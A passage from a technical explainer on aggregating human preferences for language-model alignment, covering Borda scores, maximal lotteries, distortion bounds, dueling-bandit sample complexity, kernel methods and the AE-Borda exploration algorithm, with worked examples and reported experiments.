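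How stable the lottery is depends on the preferences. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent, whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 33%, 33.5% and 33.5% of the population, fully optimising a fitted reward produces only one answer. If the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, it produces only one answer again, but a different one. In both cases, the lottery gives each answer a probability within a percentage point of one third.

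But the lottery jumps when a small change creates or breaks a cycle. If c beats a with probability 0.51 in the running example, the lottery plays c 78% of the time, a 20% and b 2%. If that probability falls to 0.49, it plays a every time. Like the Copeland score, the lottery is sensitive to small changes in probabilities near one half, but it doesn't jump this way when all the probabilities in a cycle are well away from one half.

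Kim and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the Borda rule and the maximal lottery can ignore almost half the population. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% prefer another, both rules always give the first answer. Kim and colleagues propose that each group's favourite answer should be chosen with a probability of at least some fraction of that group's share of the population. They also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that its favourite can become certain only if the group is the whole population. The Borda rule and the maximal lottery fail both requirements.

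Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and chooses that person's favourite, meets both. In Borda's election of 21 voters, it would choose A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%, in proportion to their first places. The maximal lottery always chooses C, which only six voters rank first. The drawback of proportionality here is that A is chosen most often, although 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. C would win about 59% of the time against random dictatorship's choice.

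Pairwise data are not always enough to apply random dictatorship. Suppose half the population ranks a > b > c and half ranks c > b > a. Every comparison is a tie, and the first choices are a and c. If half instead ranks b > a > c and half ranks c > a > b, every comparison is still a tie, but the first choices are b and c. A method that uses only the win probabilities therefore can't distinguish these populations.

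Kim and colleagues therefore work with the whole set of first-choice shares that fit the data. If each person has a consistent ranking, people who rank option a first vote for it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed a's lowest win rate. In the running example the lowest win rates are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. These add up to 0.9, but the shares must add up to 1, so no set of shares fits the data. In Condorcet's paradox each option's lowest win rate is 1/3, so each share must be exactly 1/3. They also propose an adjustable rule that trades proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner.

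A mixed strategy produces variety, but not necessarily in proportion to preferences. Shi and colleagues prove that, even under Bradley–Terry, no smooth payoff can in general guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution of preferences.

### Worst-case loss of average utility

*Distortion of AI Alignment* gives more precise versions of the earlier bounds on average utility, for the same Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 and steepness η. The distortion of a rule is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With unlimited data, the distortion of a maximal lottery is

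D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

and the Borda winner's is at most D².

| η | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion of maximal lottery | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for the lottery is short. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, the average slope of the logistic curve between utility differences of 0 and 1. Its steepest slope is 1/4. For an answer with utility u and another with utility v, these two slopes give

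σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η·(u/4 − ℓ·v).

Averaging over people and answers turns u and v into the average utilities of two policies. When the lottery faces the policy with the highest average utility, it wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side averages to at least zero. A quarter of the lottery's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the optimum, which means the optimum is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's average utility. The Borda proof compares both the winner and the optimum with an average opponent, so it uses such an inequality twice and gets D².

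No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less than D when there are many answers. Suppose η = 10, and 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every comparison comes out close to 50–50, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the data.

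When a KL limit keeps the policy close to a reference, the lottery's bound stays the same, but the distortion of a fitted reward can grow exponentially with η. The example that proves this has an excellent answer, a passable one and a niche one. Most comparisons involve the excellent answer, but the reference policy almost never produces it, so training can only choose between the other two. The majority slightly prefers the passable answer to the niche one, but this barely affects the fitted rewards because the majority nearly always rejects both in favour of the excellent one. A tiny minority that loves the niche answer is then enough to give it a higher reward than the passable one. The example relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference policy produces, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open how badly a fitted reward can do without that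 mismatch.

The lottery can still do worse than the Borda winner, despite its better worst case. With the ten T-shirts from earlier, the lottery always picks c, which 51% of people rank first and 49% rank last. The Borda winner b is everyone's first or second choice. If people value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0, b has an average utility of 0.95 and c has 0.51.

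### Training experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population, then trained one copy with a fitted reward and another with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. In the earlier example, where three of five people put blue first, the reward-trained model answered red almost every time and the self-play model answered blue. Without green among the options, both answered blue. With cyclic preferences, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained model always answered green. These results match the theory, but the task has only one prompt and three possible answers.

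Munos and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2023, on text summaries, with the large language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. Their best Nash-MD model beat the reward-trained model 59.8% of the time, and pure self-play beat it 48.9% of the time. A model trained only to beat the original model, which amounts to maximising a Borda score with the original model as opponent, beat the reward-trained model just 14.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence against fixed opponents than it looks, because that model also beat the original less often than the reward-trained one did (94.3% against 99.0%), even though that was its goal. Poor optimisation, or a mismatch between the judge and the preference model used in training, must explain part of the gap. Munos and colleagues didn't tune each method separately, and they say the test doesn't show that one approach is superior.

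A reward model can also help by averaging out noise. When Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some judgements in simulated control tasks, self-play matched reward-based training on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others.

### A different lottery for each group

One lottery for everybody can still serve some groups badly. For systems that have some information about their users, Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. Each comparison updates all of the person's groups, and someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of their lotteries. They prove that, with enough data, no fixed lottery has a noticeable advantage over this policy within any group, so the distortion bound D holds for each group separately. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches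 1.

A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and gave the learner one simulated comparison per person. The six overlapping groups included the whole population and groups based on age, coffee expertise and gender. In the worst-off group, the average distortion was 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with a single lottery for everyone. Choosing a coffee uniformly at random would have been better for that group than the single lottery, with a distortion of 1.12. The single lottery raised average utility across the whole population but lowered it for several groups.

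## How many comparisons does it take to estimate Borda scores?

The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how close the leading scores are and how much the learner can infer about other actions from a comparison between two. In the running example, the scores are 0.65 for a, 0.50 for c and 0.35 for b, and the learner estimates each action's score by its win rate against random opponents.

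### Three separate actions

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. If each of n results lies between 0 and 1, then

P(the average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Since a leads c by 0.15, the observed order is correct if every win rate is within 0.075 of the true score. The chance that at least one of the three is further off is no more than the sum of the three separate chances. To keep this total below 0.05, we need

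3 · 2e^(−2n · 0.075²) ≤ 0.05.

So e^(0.01125n) must be at least 120, which means n must be at least ln(120)/0.01125 ≈ 425.6. The learner needs 426 comparisons per action, or 1,278 in total.

This figure is conservative because the inequality holds for every possible set of probabilities and we required all three scores to be accurate. By the usual normal approximation, about 60 comparisons per action would be enough to rank action a first 95% of the time.

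A round robin halves the total because each comparison counts for both actions. Comparing each of the three pairs 213 times gives every action 426 results, so 639 comparisons are enough. Comparing a with b and c equally often also reduces the variance of a's win rate by 27%, because its opponents are no longer chosen at random.

The calculation used the gap of 0.15, which is unknown in practice. A learner therefore has to keep comparing until the confidence intervals separate, and the intervals must be valid at every check. A half-width of √(log(4Kt²/δ)/(2t)) after t comparisons per action achieves this for K actions and a total error probability of δ. Jamieson and colleagues use it with a correction for self-comparisons. In the running example, b would typically drop out after about 390 comparisons, while a and c would need about 1,820 each. The total is about 4,000, roughly three times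 the number needed when the gap is known.

### The general cost

Halving a gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. Up to logarithmic factors, finding the Borda winner therefore takes

Σ 1/(B'(winner) − B'(i))², summed over all i other than the winner.

In the running example, c contributes 1/0.15², about 44, and b contributes 1/0.30², about 11. Actions that score close to the best add the most to the sum, and clearly bad actions add little.

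This can take far fewer comparisons than looking for a Condorcet winner. With the ten T-shirts from earlier, if everyone ranks the other eight designs in the same order, the Borda sum is about 129. The figure for identifying c as the Condorcet winner is 90,000 on the same scale, because c wins every contest by only 0.01.

Jamieson and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this sum by more than logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers matrices with at least four actions whose entries all lie between 3/8 and 5/8. If a method finds the Borda winner with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.15, its average number of comparisons is at least (1/90) · log(1/(2δ)) times the sum. The proof uses the fact that a rival would be the winner if its win rate against almost every other action were higher by slightly more than its gap. The number of comparisons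 needed to rule this out is about one over the squared gap.

The theorem shows how the number of comparisons grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. Suppose one action beats each of nine others with probability 0.59 and those nine tie with each other, so every gap is 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 23 comparisons, while the Hoeffding calculation above gives about 12,000.

### Equal gaps, different structure

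Two preference matrices can have almost the same Borda scores even though one is much harder than the other for a learner that knows their structure. Jamieson and colleagues construct such a pair, which we can illustrate with 101 actions.

In the first matrix, actions 1 and 2 tie with each other and beat each of the other 99 with probability 0.75, except that action 1 beats one of the 99 with probability 0.95. In the second matrix, action 1's probability of beating each of the 99 is 0.002 higher than action 2's, and it beats action 2 with probability 0.502. In both matrices, action 1's Borda score is about 0.002 higher than action 2's, and the other actions are about 0.25 behind.

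Suppose the learner knows the matrix but not which action is which. A few random comparisons per action are enough to find the two leaders. In the first matrix, the learner can then look for the one large difference by comparing each leader with each of the 99 opponents about 1/0.2² = 25 times, for a total of about 5,000 comparisons. In the second matrix, every difference is about 0.002, so it needs about 1/0.002² = 250,000 comparisons. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

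A learner that doesn't know the structure can't save these comparisons and still be reliable on every matrix. Even if it finds the one large difference, it has to rule out that action 2 makes up for it with a tiny advantage against every other action. It can skip that check only by assuming that no such advantage exists.

Jamieson and colleagues assume sparsity. For a given rival, we take the k opponents against which its win rate differs most from the winner's. The winner must have a lead over the rival when these k opponents and the direct contest are counted together, and the differences on any other k opponents may add up to at most a third of that lead. In the first matrix, k = 1 is enough.

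Their algorithm, Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS), draws one opponent per round from the full list and compares it with every remaining action. Like an ordinary elimination method, it drops an action whose overall win rate is clearly lower than another's. It also drops an action that already does clearly worse than another against the k opponents where their observed win rates differ most. When sparsity holds, this can reduce the number of comparisons needed to eliminate an action with a close score to roughly (k+1)²/K of its usual level, which is 4% for the first matrix.

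In simulations on the first matrix with 10 to 80 actions, the number of comparisons SECS needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of actions, but without the sparsity rule it grew with the square of the number of actions. The researchers then used the MSLR search data, with 136 simple search engines, and a similar set with 46. Each comparison picked two documents at random, and the engine whose order matched human relevance judgements won. For small k, SECS needed as few as half the comparisons, and it found the right winner in all 75 runs of every reported setting.

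A saving of half is useful but much smaller than one would expect from the first matrix. The test was also somewhat favourable, because Jamieson and colleagues removed one engine whose score was very close to the best and whose differences didn't fit the pattern, and they used a looser elimination threshold than their proof allows. They suggest setting k to 5, but the learner has to choose it without knowing the right value.

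### Sharing information through features

So far, a comparison between two actions has revealed nothing about a third. With a thousand actions this is wasteful, because many of them probably resemble one another. Wu and colleagues describe each pair by a list of d known numbers, φ(i, j), and assume that

p(i, j) = ρ(φ(i, j) · θ),

where ρ is a known link function and θ is a list of d unknown weights that all pairs share.

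For example, suppose 100 sports teams each play one of three styles, where style A has an edge over B, B over C, and C over A. One feature of a pair could be the difference between the teams' budgets, and another could be +1, −1 or 0, depending on whose style has the edge. A match between any two teams then helps to estimate the two weights that determine the win probabilities for all 4,950 pairs. The style feature also lets the model represent a Condorcet cycle. If every feature were instead a difference between the two teams' individual values, as with budgets, the model with a logistic link would be a Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent such a cycle.

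The learner chooses the weights that make the observed results most probable. At this maximum, the predicted total of each feature, weighted by win probability, equals the observed total over the wins. The learner then averages the predicted probabilities over all opponents:

estimated B(i) = (1/K) · Σ ρ(φ(i, j) · θ), summed over all j, with the fitted θ.

The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so an error of 0.1 in every log-odds changes a Borda score by at most 0.025. But the weights are hard to estimate when most contests are one-sided. The slope at a win probability of p is p(1 − p), which falls to about 0.01 at 99%, so each result at that probability provides little information about the weights. The error bound of Wu and colleagues therefore grows as the smallest relevant slope shrinks.

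The choice of pairs matters too. The method uses a G-optimal design, which spreads the comparisons so that the prediction for the least certain pair is as precise as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that such a design needs at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs, where d is the number of features. With a thousand actions and ten features, that is 55 pairs out of 499,500.

Estimating every Borda score to within ε then takes about d · log(K)/ε² comparisons, ignoring constants and the effect of the slope, instead of K/ε² when each action is estimated separately. With K = 1,000 and d = 10, the factor in front of 1/ε² falls from 1,000 to about 70. This saving depends on the model being right. If the features leave out something that affects the results, more comparisons make the estimates more precise but don't remove the error this causes.

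### Kernel ridge regression

If nobody knows which features matter, the learner can assume only that similar actions in similar contexts have similar Borda scores. A kernel k(z, z') measures this similarity, where z is a context-action pair. The common squared-exponential kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical points and falls smoothly towards zero as the distance between points grows.

Because the opponents are random, each result equals the Borda score of the chosen action plus noise that averages to zero. Mehta and colleagues can therefore use kernel ridge regression, which finds the function f that minimises

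Σ (f(z_i) − w_i)² + λ · ‖f‖²,

where w_i is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The norm ‖f‖ is larger for functions that are large or change quickly, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises them. The solution has a formula. If k(z) lists the similarities between z and the points already compared, M is the matrix of similarities among those points, and w lists the results, then

mean(z) = k(z)ᵀ (M + λI)⁻¹ w,

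width(z)² = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (M + λI)⁻¹ k(z).

These are also the formulas for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Wins and losses aren't Gaussian, but Xu and colleagues point out that the Gaussian assumption is used only to derive the formulas, and the guarantees don't depend on it.

Suppose λ = 1 and the learner has compared a single action 20 times, of which it won 13. The table shows what this implies for actions with different similarities to that action.

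| Similarity | Mean | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the action itself) | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean falls towards zero where there is no information. Subtracting 1/2 from each result before the fit, and adding it back afterwards, would make the mean fall towards 1/2 instead, which is a more sensible default for a Borda score.

The width shows where the learner is relatively uncertain, but it isn't yet a confidence interval. For that, we multiply it by a factor β, so that the true score lies within β · width of the mean. Mehta and colleagues adapt their multiplier from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017), which uses

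β = B + R · √(2(Φ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Here B is an upper limit on the norm of the Borda function, R measures the noise (1/2 is enough for wins and losses), and Φ is the information gain. If the action in the table were the only one, B = 1 would be enough and Φ would be about 1.5. With δ = 0.05, β would be about 2.7, which gives an interval of 0.62 ± 0.58. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.65 ± 0.30 from the same results. The kernel interval is wider partly because it holds after any number of comparisons. It becomes worthwhile only when there are many similar actions and the results for one help estimate the scores of the others.

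The learner must also know B, and this is hard to justify. Mehta and colleagues assume a common limit on the norms of the reward and the Borda function, because a limit on the first doesn't easily give one on the second. They tested this assumption by simulating 1,000 reward functions in each of six settings. The Borda function had a smaller norm than the reward every time in four settings, 89% of the time in a fifth, and only 16% of the time in the simplest, which had one action dimension and no context.

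### Information gain

The information gain Φ measures how much T well-chosen noisy observations could reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the observations and the function's values:

Φ = max ½ · log det(I + M/λ), over all choices of T points.

Information gain depends on the kernel and the action space, not on the results of the comparisons. If the kernel treats 1,000 actions as unrelated, 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over them have an information gain of 500 · log(11), about 1,200, when λ = 1. If it treats all the actions as identical, the gain is ½ · log(10,001), about 4.6. Information gain is therefore a rough count of the separate values the learner has to estimate.

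The squared widths at the points compared add up to at most a constant times Φ, so after T comparisons a typical width is about √(Φ/T). Multiplying the width by the multiplier, which is about √Φ, gives an average interval half-width of about Φ/√T. Reducing this half-width to ε takes enough comparisons to make T/Φ² about 1/ε².

For a linear kernel, where the score is a weighted sum of d features, Φ grows like d · log T. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows like (log T)^(d+1), where d counts the dimensions of the contexts and actions together. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log T and makes √T about 32 times larger. With d = 2, the squared-exponential formula for Φ grows by a factor of 8, so the average half-width shrinks to about a quarter of its size. With d = 10, the formula grows by a factor of 2,048, so the bound gets worse. The guarantee still holds for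 large enough T, but it is not useful at any realistic number of comparisons.

Better mathematics probably won't change this by much. In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz (2026) derives upper bounds on the information gain for the squared-exponential kernel and the rougher Matérn kernels, and proves that they can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

It is less clear that the extra √Φ in the multiplier is necessary. It appears because earlier results influence what the learner compares next. If an action loses its first few comparisons by bad luck, the learner may abandon it, and its estimate then stays too low. When the learner fixes the list of comparisons in advance, the multiplier usually needs to grow only logarithmically with T, so the number of comparisons required falls from about Φ²/ε² to about Φ/ε². Better confidence intervals cannot always remove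 the √Φ term, because Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, construct a kernel and a way of choosing points for which it is unavoidable. Whether it can be avoided for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels is still unknown.

### Comparisons with the wrong opponents

Everything above assumes that the learner draws opponents from the intended distribution. Many data sets come from earlier systems that chose opponents differently, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove the resulting bias.

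In the earlier example, where a met c nine times out of ten, averaging a's separate win rates against b and c corrected the bias. Reweighting also corrects it, by multiplying each result by the intended probability of its opponent divided by the actual probability. Results against b get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and results against c get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The table shows how precise each estimate is after 1,000 comparisons.

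| Estimate | Expected value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.45 | 0.016 |
| Reweighted results | 0.65 | 0.044 |
| Average of the two separate win rates | 0.65 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 new comparisons with uniform opponents | 0.65 | 0.015 |

Both corrections remove the bias, but reweighting is much noisier here because the number of meetings with b varies by chance and each win against b counts five times. Averaging separate win rates avoids this problem and doesn't require the learner to know how the old system drew opponents. But the error bound that Akash and colleagues prove for such an average depends on the opponent the action has met least often. With thousands of possible opponents, the action may never meet most of them.

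If a and b have never been compared, neither correction works. Even with a perfect estimate of a's win rate against c, a's Borda score could be anything from 0.20 to 0.70. The learner then needs a model to predict the missing win rate from the others, and the result depends on the model. From the comparisons of a with c and b with c, Bradley–Terry would infer that a beats b 31% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The score for a would then be 0.35, which would rank it last instead of first.

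A pairwise model like that of Wu and colleagues can do better if its features capture the cycle. It averages predictions over all opponents, so if the model is correct, the old sampling affects the precision of its estimates but doesn't bias them. For the linear version, p(i, j) = 1/2 + φ(i, j) · θ, Wu and colleagues also combine the model with reweighting. If both actions in a pair are drawn independently from a known distribution, and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the resulting pairs, then Q⁻¹φw is an unbiased estimate of θ from a single result w. The sampling must cover enough different pairs for Q to be invertible, and the estimate becomes very noisy when Q is close to singular.

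Public rankings of AI systems face the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, fits a Bradley–Terry model because average win rates can mislead when models face opponents of different strengths. But the fit assumes unbiased sampling. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks coding agents by votes on the browser games they build, gives more weight to votes on matchups that its sampler rarely picks. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model and reports each agent's predicted win rate against a uniform average of the others. The weighting brings the fit closer to what evenly compared pairs would give, and so closer to the uniform Borda ranking.

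## Why explore optimistically but choose the final policy pessimistically?

A learner that controls its own comparisons can draw opponents from the right distribution, but it still has to decide which comparisons to make and what to recommend when they run out. AE-Borda (AE for "active exploration"), an algorithm by Mehta and colleagues, uses the same confidence intervals for both decisions. It explores actions with high upper bounds because they might be excellent, then recommends actions with high lower bounds because they are almost certainly good. It aims for low simple regret, which depends only on the final recommendation, so trying a poor action uses up a comparison but adds no regret.

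### The algorithm step by step

1. The learner starts with a few comparisons in which it picks the context and both actions at random.
2. It fits the Borda function by kernel ridge regression, which gives every action in every context an estimate and a width. After t rounds, the upper bound U_t(x, a) is the estimate plus β times the width, and the lower bound L_t(x, a) is the estimate minus the same amount.
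3. In each context, it subtracts the highest lower bound of any action from the highest upper bound of any action. It picks the context where this gap is largest.
4. In that context, it picks the action with the highest upper bound, compares it with a uniformly random opponent, and returns to step 2.
5. After T comparisons, the final policy picks in each context the action whose lower bound reached the highest value in any round.

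For example, suppose the estimates in two contexts are as follows, leaving out clearly worse actions:

| Context | Action | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.62 ± 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 1 | B | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 2 | C | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | D | 0.30 ± 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The gap is 0.77 − 0.55 = 0.22 in context 1 and 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 in context 2, so the learner goes to context 1 and tests A. It ignores D, which has the widest interval, because D's upper bound is below C's lower bound. In *Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mehta and colleagues (2022) designed these rules for problems with numerical rewards. They point out that the learner doesn't need accurate values everywhere, because it only has to find the best action in each context.

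If the comparisons ran out now, the final policy would pick C in context 2 and B in context 1.

### Why the final choice uses lower bounds

B is the pessimistic choice despite A's higher estimate, because B's true score is at least 0.55, while A's could be as low as 0.47. But in this example, choosing A limits regret more tightly. Choosing A can lose at most 0.14, when A's score is 0.47 and B's is 0.61, while choosing B loses 0.22 if A's score is 0.77 and B's is 0.55. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, also has an example in which maximizing the lowest possible score and minimizing the worst-case regret lead to different choices.

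The case for choosing by lower bound is stronger when many actions are poorly measured, because some of them will look good by luck. Suppose 100 actions each have a true score of 0.50 and an interval of ±0.15, and one has a true score of 0.58 and an interval of ±0.03. The errors are independent and Gaussian, and the intervals are just wide enough that all 101 contain their true scores at once 95% of the time. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then picks one of the 100 worse actions about 93% of the time, while choosing the one with the highest lower bound picks the best action more than 99.9% of the time.

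There is also a general guarantee. Let a* be the best action in some context, â the action with the highest lower bound, and h(a) the half-width of an action's interval. If the intervals contain the true scores, then

score(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ score(a*) − 2h(a*).

So the chosen action's score falls short of the best by at most twice the uncertainty at the best action, however uncertain the other scores are. If the learner instead picked the action with the highest estimate, â, a similar argument would bound the shortfall by h(a*) + h(â). This bound depends on the uncertainty of the chosen action, which could be poorly measured.

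Pessimism therefore reduces the problem to measuring one action well. The learner doesn't know which action that is, so it explores optimistically. If it explored by lower bounds, it would keep testing B in context 1 and might never find out whether A is better. An optimistic learner tests A until its interval is narrow. If A turns out to score 0.70 ± 0.04, its lower bound is above B's upper bound, and the final policy switches to A. If A scores 0.50 ± 0.04, its upper bound is below B's lower bound, and the final policy keeps B. An upper bound can be high merely because the learner knows little about an action. Further comparisons correct this during learning, but none follow the choice of the final policy, so that choice uses lower bounds.

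### The guarantee in every context

The confidence level is set so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true Borda scores in all rounds at once. Assume that they do. For any context x and any round t,

f_r(x, a*) − f_r(x, â) ≤ max_a U_t(x, a) − max_a L_t(x, a),

where â is now the action that the final policy picks in x. The best action's score can't exceed the highest upper bound. The chosen action's score is at least its own best lower bound, which is the highest that any action reached in any round. The rest of the proof bounds the gap on the right:

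- In round t the learner went to the context with the largest gap, x_t. The gap in x is therefore no larger than the gap in x_t.
- In x_t the learner tried a_t, the action with the highest upper bound. The highest lower bound there is at least a_t's own, so the gap is at most U_t(x_t, a_t) − L_t(x_t, a_t), which is 2β times the width at the point the learner was about to test.
- This holds in every round, so it also holds for the average over rounds. By the earlier limit on the squared widths, the average width is at most √(CΦ/T), where C is a constant and Φ is the information gain.

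Since β never decreases, its last value β_T gives a bound for every context at once:

f_r(x, a*) − f_r(x, â) ≤ 2β_T · √(CΦ/T), with β_T = 2B + √(2(Φ + 1 + log(2/δ))),

where B is the assumed limit on the norm of the Borda function. For a fixed δ, the bound is of order (Φ + B√Φ)/√T. The theorem that Mehta and colleagues state has B in place of B√Φ, because the last line of their proof drops a factor of √Φ. With a fixed B and growing Φ, this doesn't change the rate.

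The first step in the list extends the guarantee to contexts the learner never visited. If the learner drew contexts at random, the gap in x could be larger than the gaps in the contexts it saw. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Das and colleagues that random contexts can leave a shortfall that doesn't shrink at all.

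Because AE-Borda covers the worst context, it keeps returning to a prompt that resembles no other until that prompt's gap is as small as the others', even if no user will ever type it. A developer who cares about the average user would do better to weight contexts by how often they occur.

Optimistic exploration can also need more comparisons than choosing them all in advance, as explained earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge such a gap for their own method and note that it exists even in simple linear bandits.

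### From Borda scores to rewards

Mehta and colleagues state their result in units of reward. They define the regret of a policy π as

max over x of [max_a r(x, a) − r(x, π(x))],

the shortfall in the context where the policy does worst. The definition only makes sense if there is a true reward r, and they assume one that produces the preferences through a link function. They also rely on the known norm limit B discussed earlier, for both r and the Borda function. Finally, they assume that there is a constant L₁ such that

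r(x, a*) − r(x, a) ≤ L₁ · (f_r(x, a*) − f_r(x, a))

for every action in every context. The reward regret is then at most L₁ times the bound above.

The size of L₁ depends on how flat the link function gets. The Borda gap between two actions is the difference in their win probabilities, averaged over opponents. For each opponent, this difference is at least the reward gap times the link function's smallest slope, so L₁ can be one over that slope. The link function must be steep enough over the whole range of reward differences. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the condition, note that the usual link functions meet it only if the rewards are bounded. The norm limit bounds them, because with a standard kernel no reward can exceed B in size. But the smallest slope of the logistic function still shrinks exponentially as the rewards spread out.

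| Rewards between | Best action beats worst | L₁ up to | Comparisons multiplied by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| −2 and 2 | 98.2% | 57 | 3,200 |
| −3 and 3 | 99.75% | 405 | 164,000 |
| −5 and 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

The last column is L₁² because the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) also gives a figure above 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5.

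Such factors can occur, but they depend on the opponents. Suppose the best two actions have rewards of 5 and 4, and nearly all the others have −5. The best action beats a typical opponent 99.995% of the time, and the runner-up 99.988% of the time. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a Borda gap of only 0.00008, so the conversion factor is about 13,000. With ten actions, the factor is only about 22, because the top two make up a fifth of the opponents and their win rates against either of those two differ by 23 percentage points. Large factors arise mainly in large action spaces, where a random opponent is almost never a good one.

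The obvious remedy is a stronger opponent. Against an opponent with a reward of 4, the same two actions win 73% and 50% of the time, and the conversion factor is 4.3. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm for language models on this idea in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They measure regret by the probability of beating a fixed sampler, which is Borda regret with the sampler as the opponent distribution. They prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 above its opponent's, its reward shortfall is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability. R_max is the width of the reward range, so for rewards between −5 and 5 the factor is 200. To keep rewards within this margin, their learner works in stages and uses the policy from each stage as the opponent in the next. The number of comparisons then grows polynomially, rather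 than exponentially, with the reward range.

Two papers from 2026 address the problem by choosing the two actions together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, pick one action by its estimated reward, then an opponent that has a high estimated reward or whose reward difference from the first action is very uncertain. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. Both methods move the exponential factor from the main term of the regret bound to one that matters less as the number of rounds grows. In a short run with widely spread rewards, that term may still be the larger one.

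All three solutions require a Bradley–Terry reward. If preferences are cyclic, changing the opponents changes the objective, and the learner may keep cycling through actions instead of settling on one.

### What survives without a reward

The proof for Borda scores never uses the reward, the link function or L₁. This suggests a more general result, inferred here from the proof and not stated as a theorem by Mehta and colleagues. If the Borda function has norm at most B and the learner draws each opponent uniformly, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's Borda score is within 2β_T · √(CΦ/T) of the best possible score in every context. This holds for any preference function, cyclic or not. It also holds for any other opponent distribution, provided that the score is defined using that distribution and the learner draws from it throughout.

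The argument holds because, with random opponents, the kernel regression works even if the comparisons contradict one another.

If we treat the three actions in the running example as unrelated, the norm of the Borda function is the square root of 0.60² + 0.40² + 0.50², about 0.88, so B = 1 is enough. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the formula guarantees a regret below 0.10, the gap between a and c, after about 1.9 million comparisons. The simple elimination method described earlier needed about 4,000. The formula is therefore useful for showing how the regret shrinks, but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

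The learner can get a much better guarantee from its own intervals. In every round it already computes the largest gap, across contexts, between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. This gap is a valid limit on the Borda regret in every context. If the learner spread its comparisons evenly over the three actions, the gap would fall below 0.10 after roughly 80,000 comparisons. It could then stop without knowing the information gain of later rounds.

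A policy with small Borda regret wins almost as often as possible against random opponents, but it may not beat every one of them.

### The synthetic test

Mehta and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten randomly generated reward functions, each with a one-dimensional context and a one-dimensional action. A Bradley–Terry model turned the rewards into comparisons. Each run began with 25 random comparisons and continued until there were 500 in total. The researchers compared AE-Borda with two other ways of choosing what to compare:

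- Uniform-Borda picks both the context and the action at random.
- UCB-Borda picks the context at random and the action by its upper bound. This is the method of Xu and colleagues with contexts added in the simplest way.

For each true reward function, the researchers measured regret in each context as the reward of the best action they found by search minus the reward of the action the policy chose. They reported the median regret over contexts and the maximum, which is the quantity in the theorem. AE-Borda had the lowest regret on both measures.

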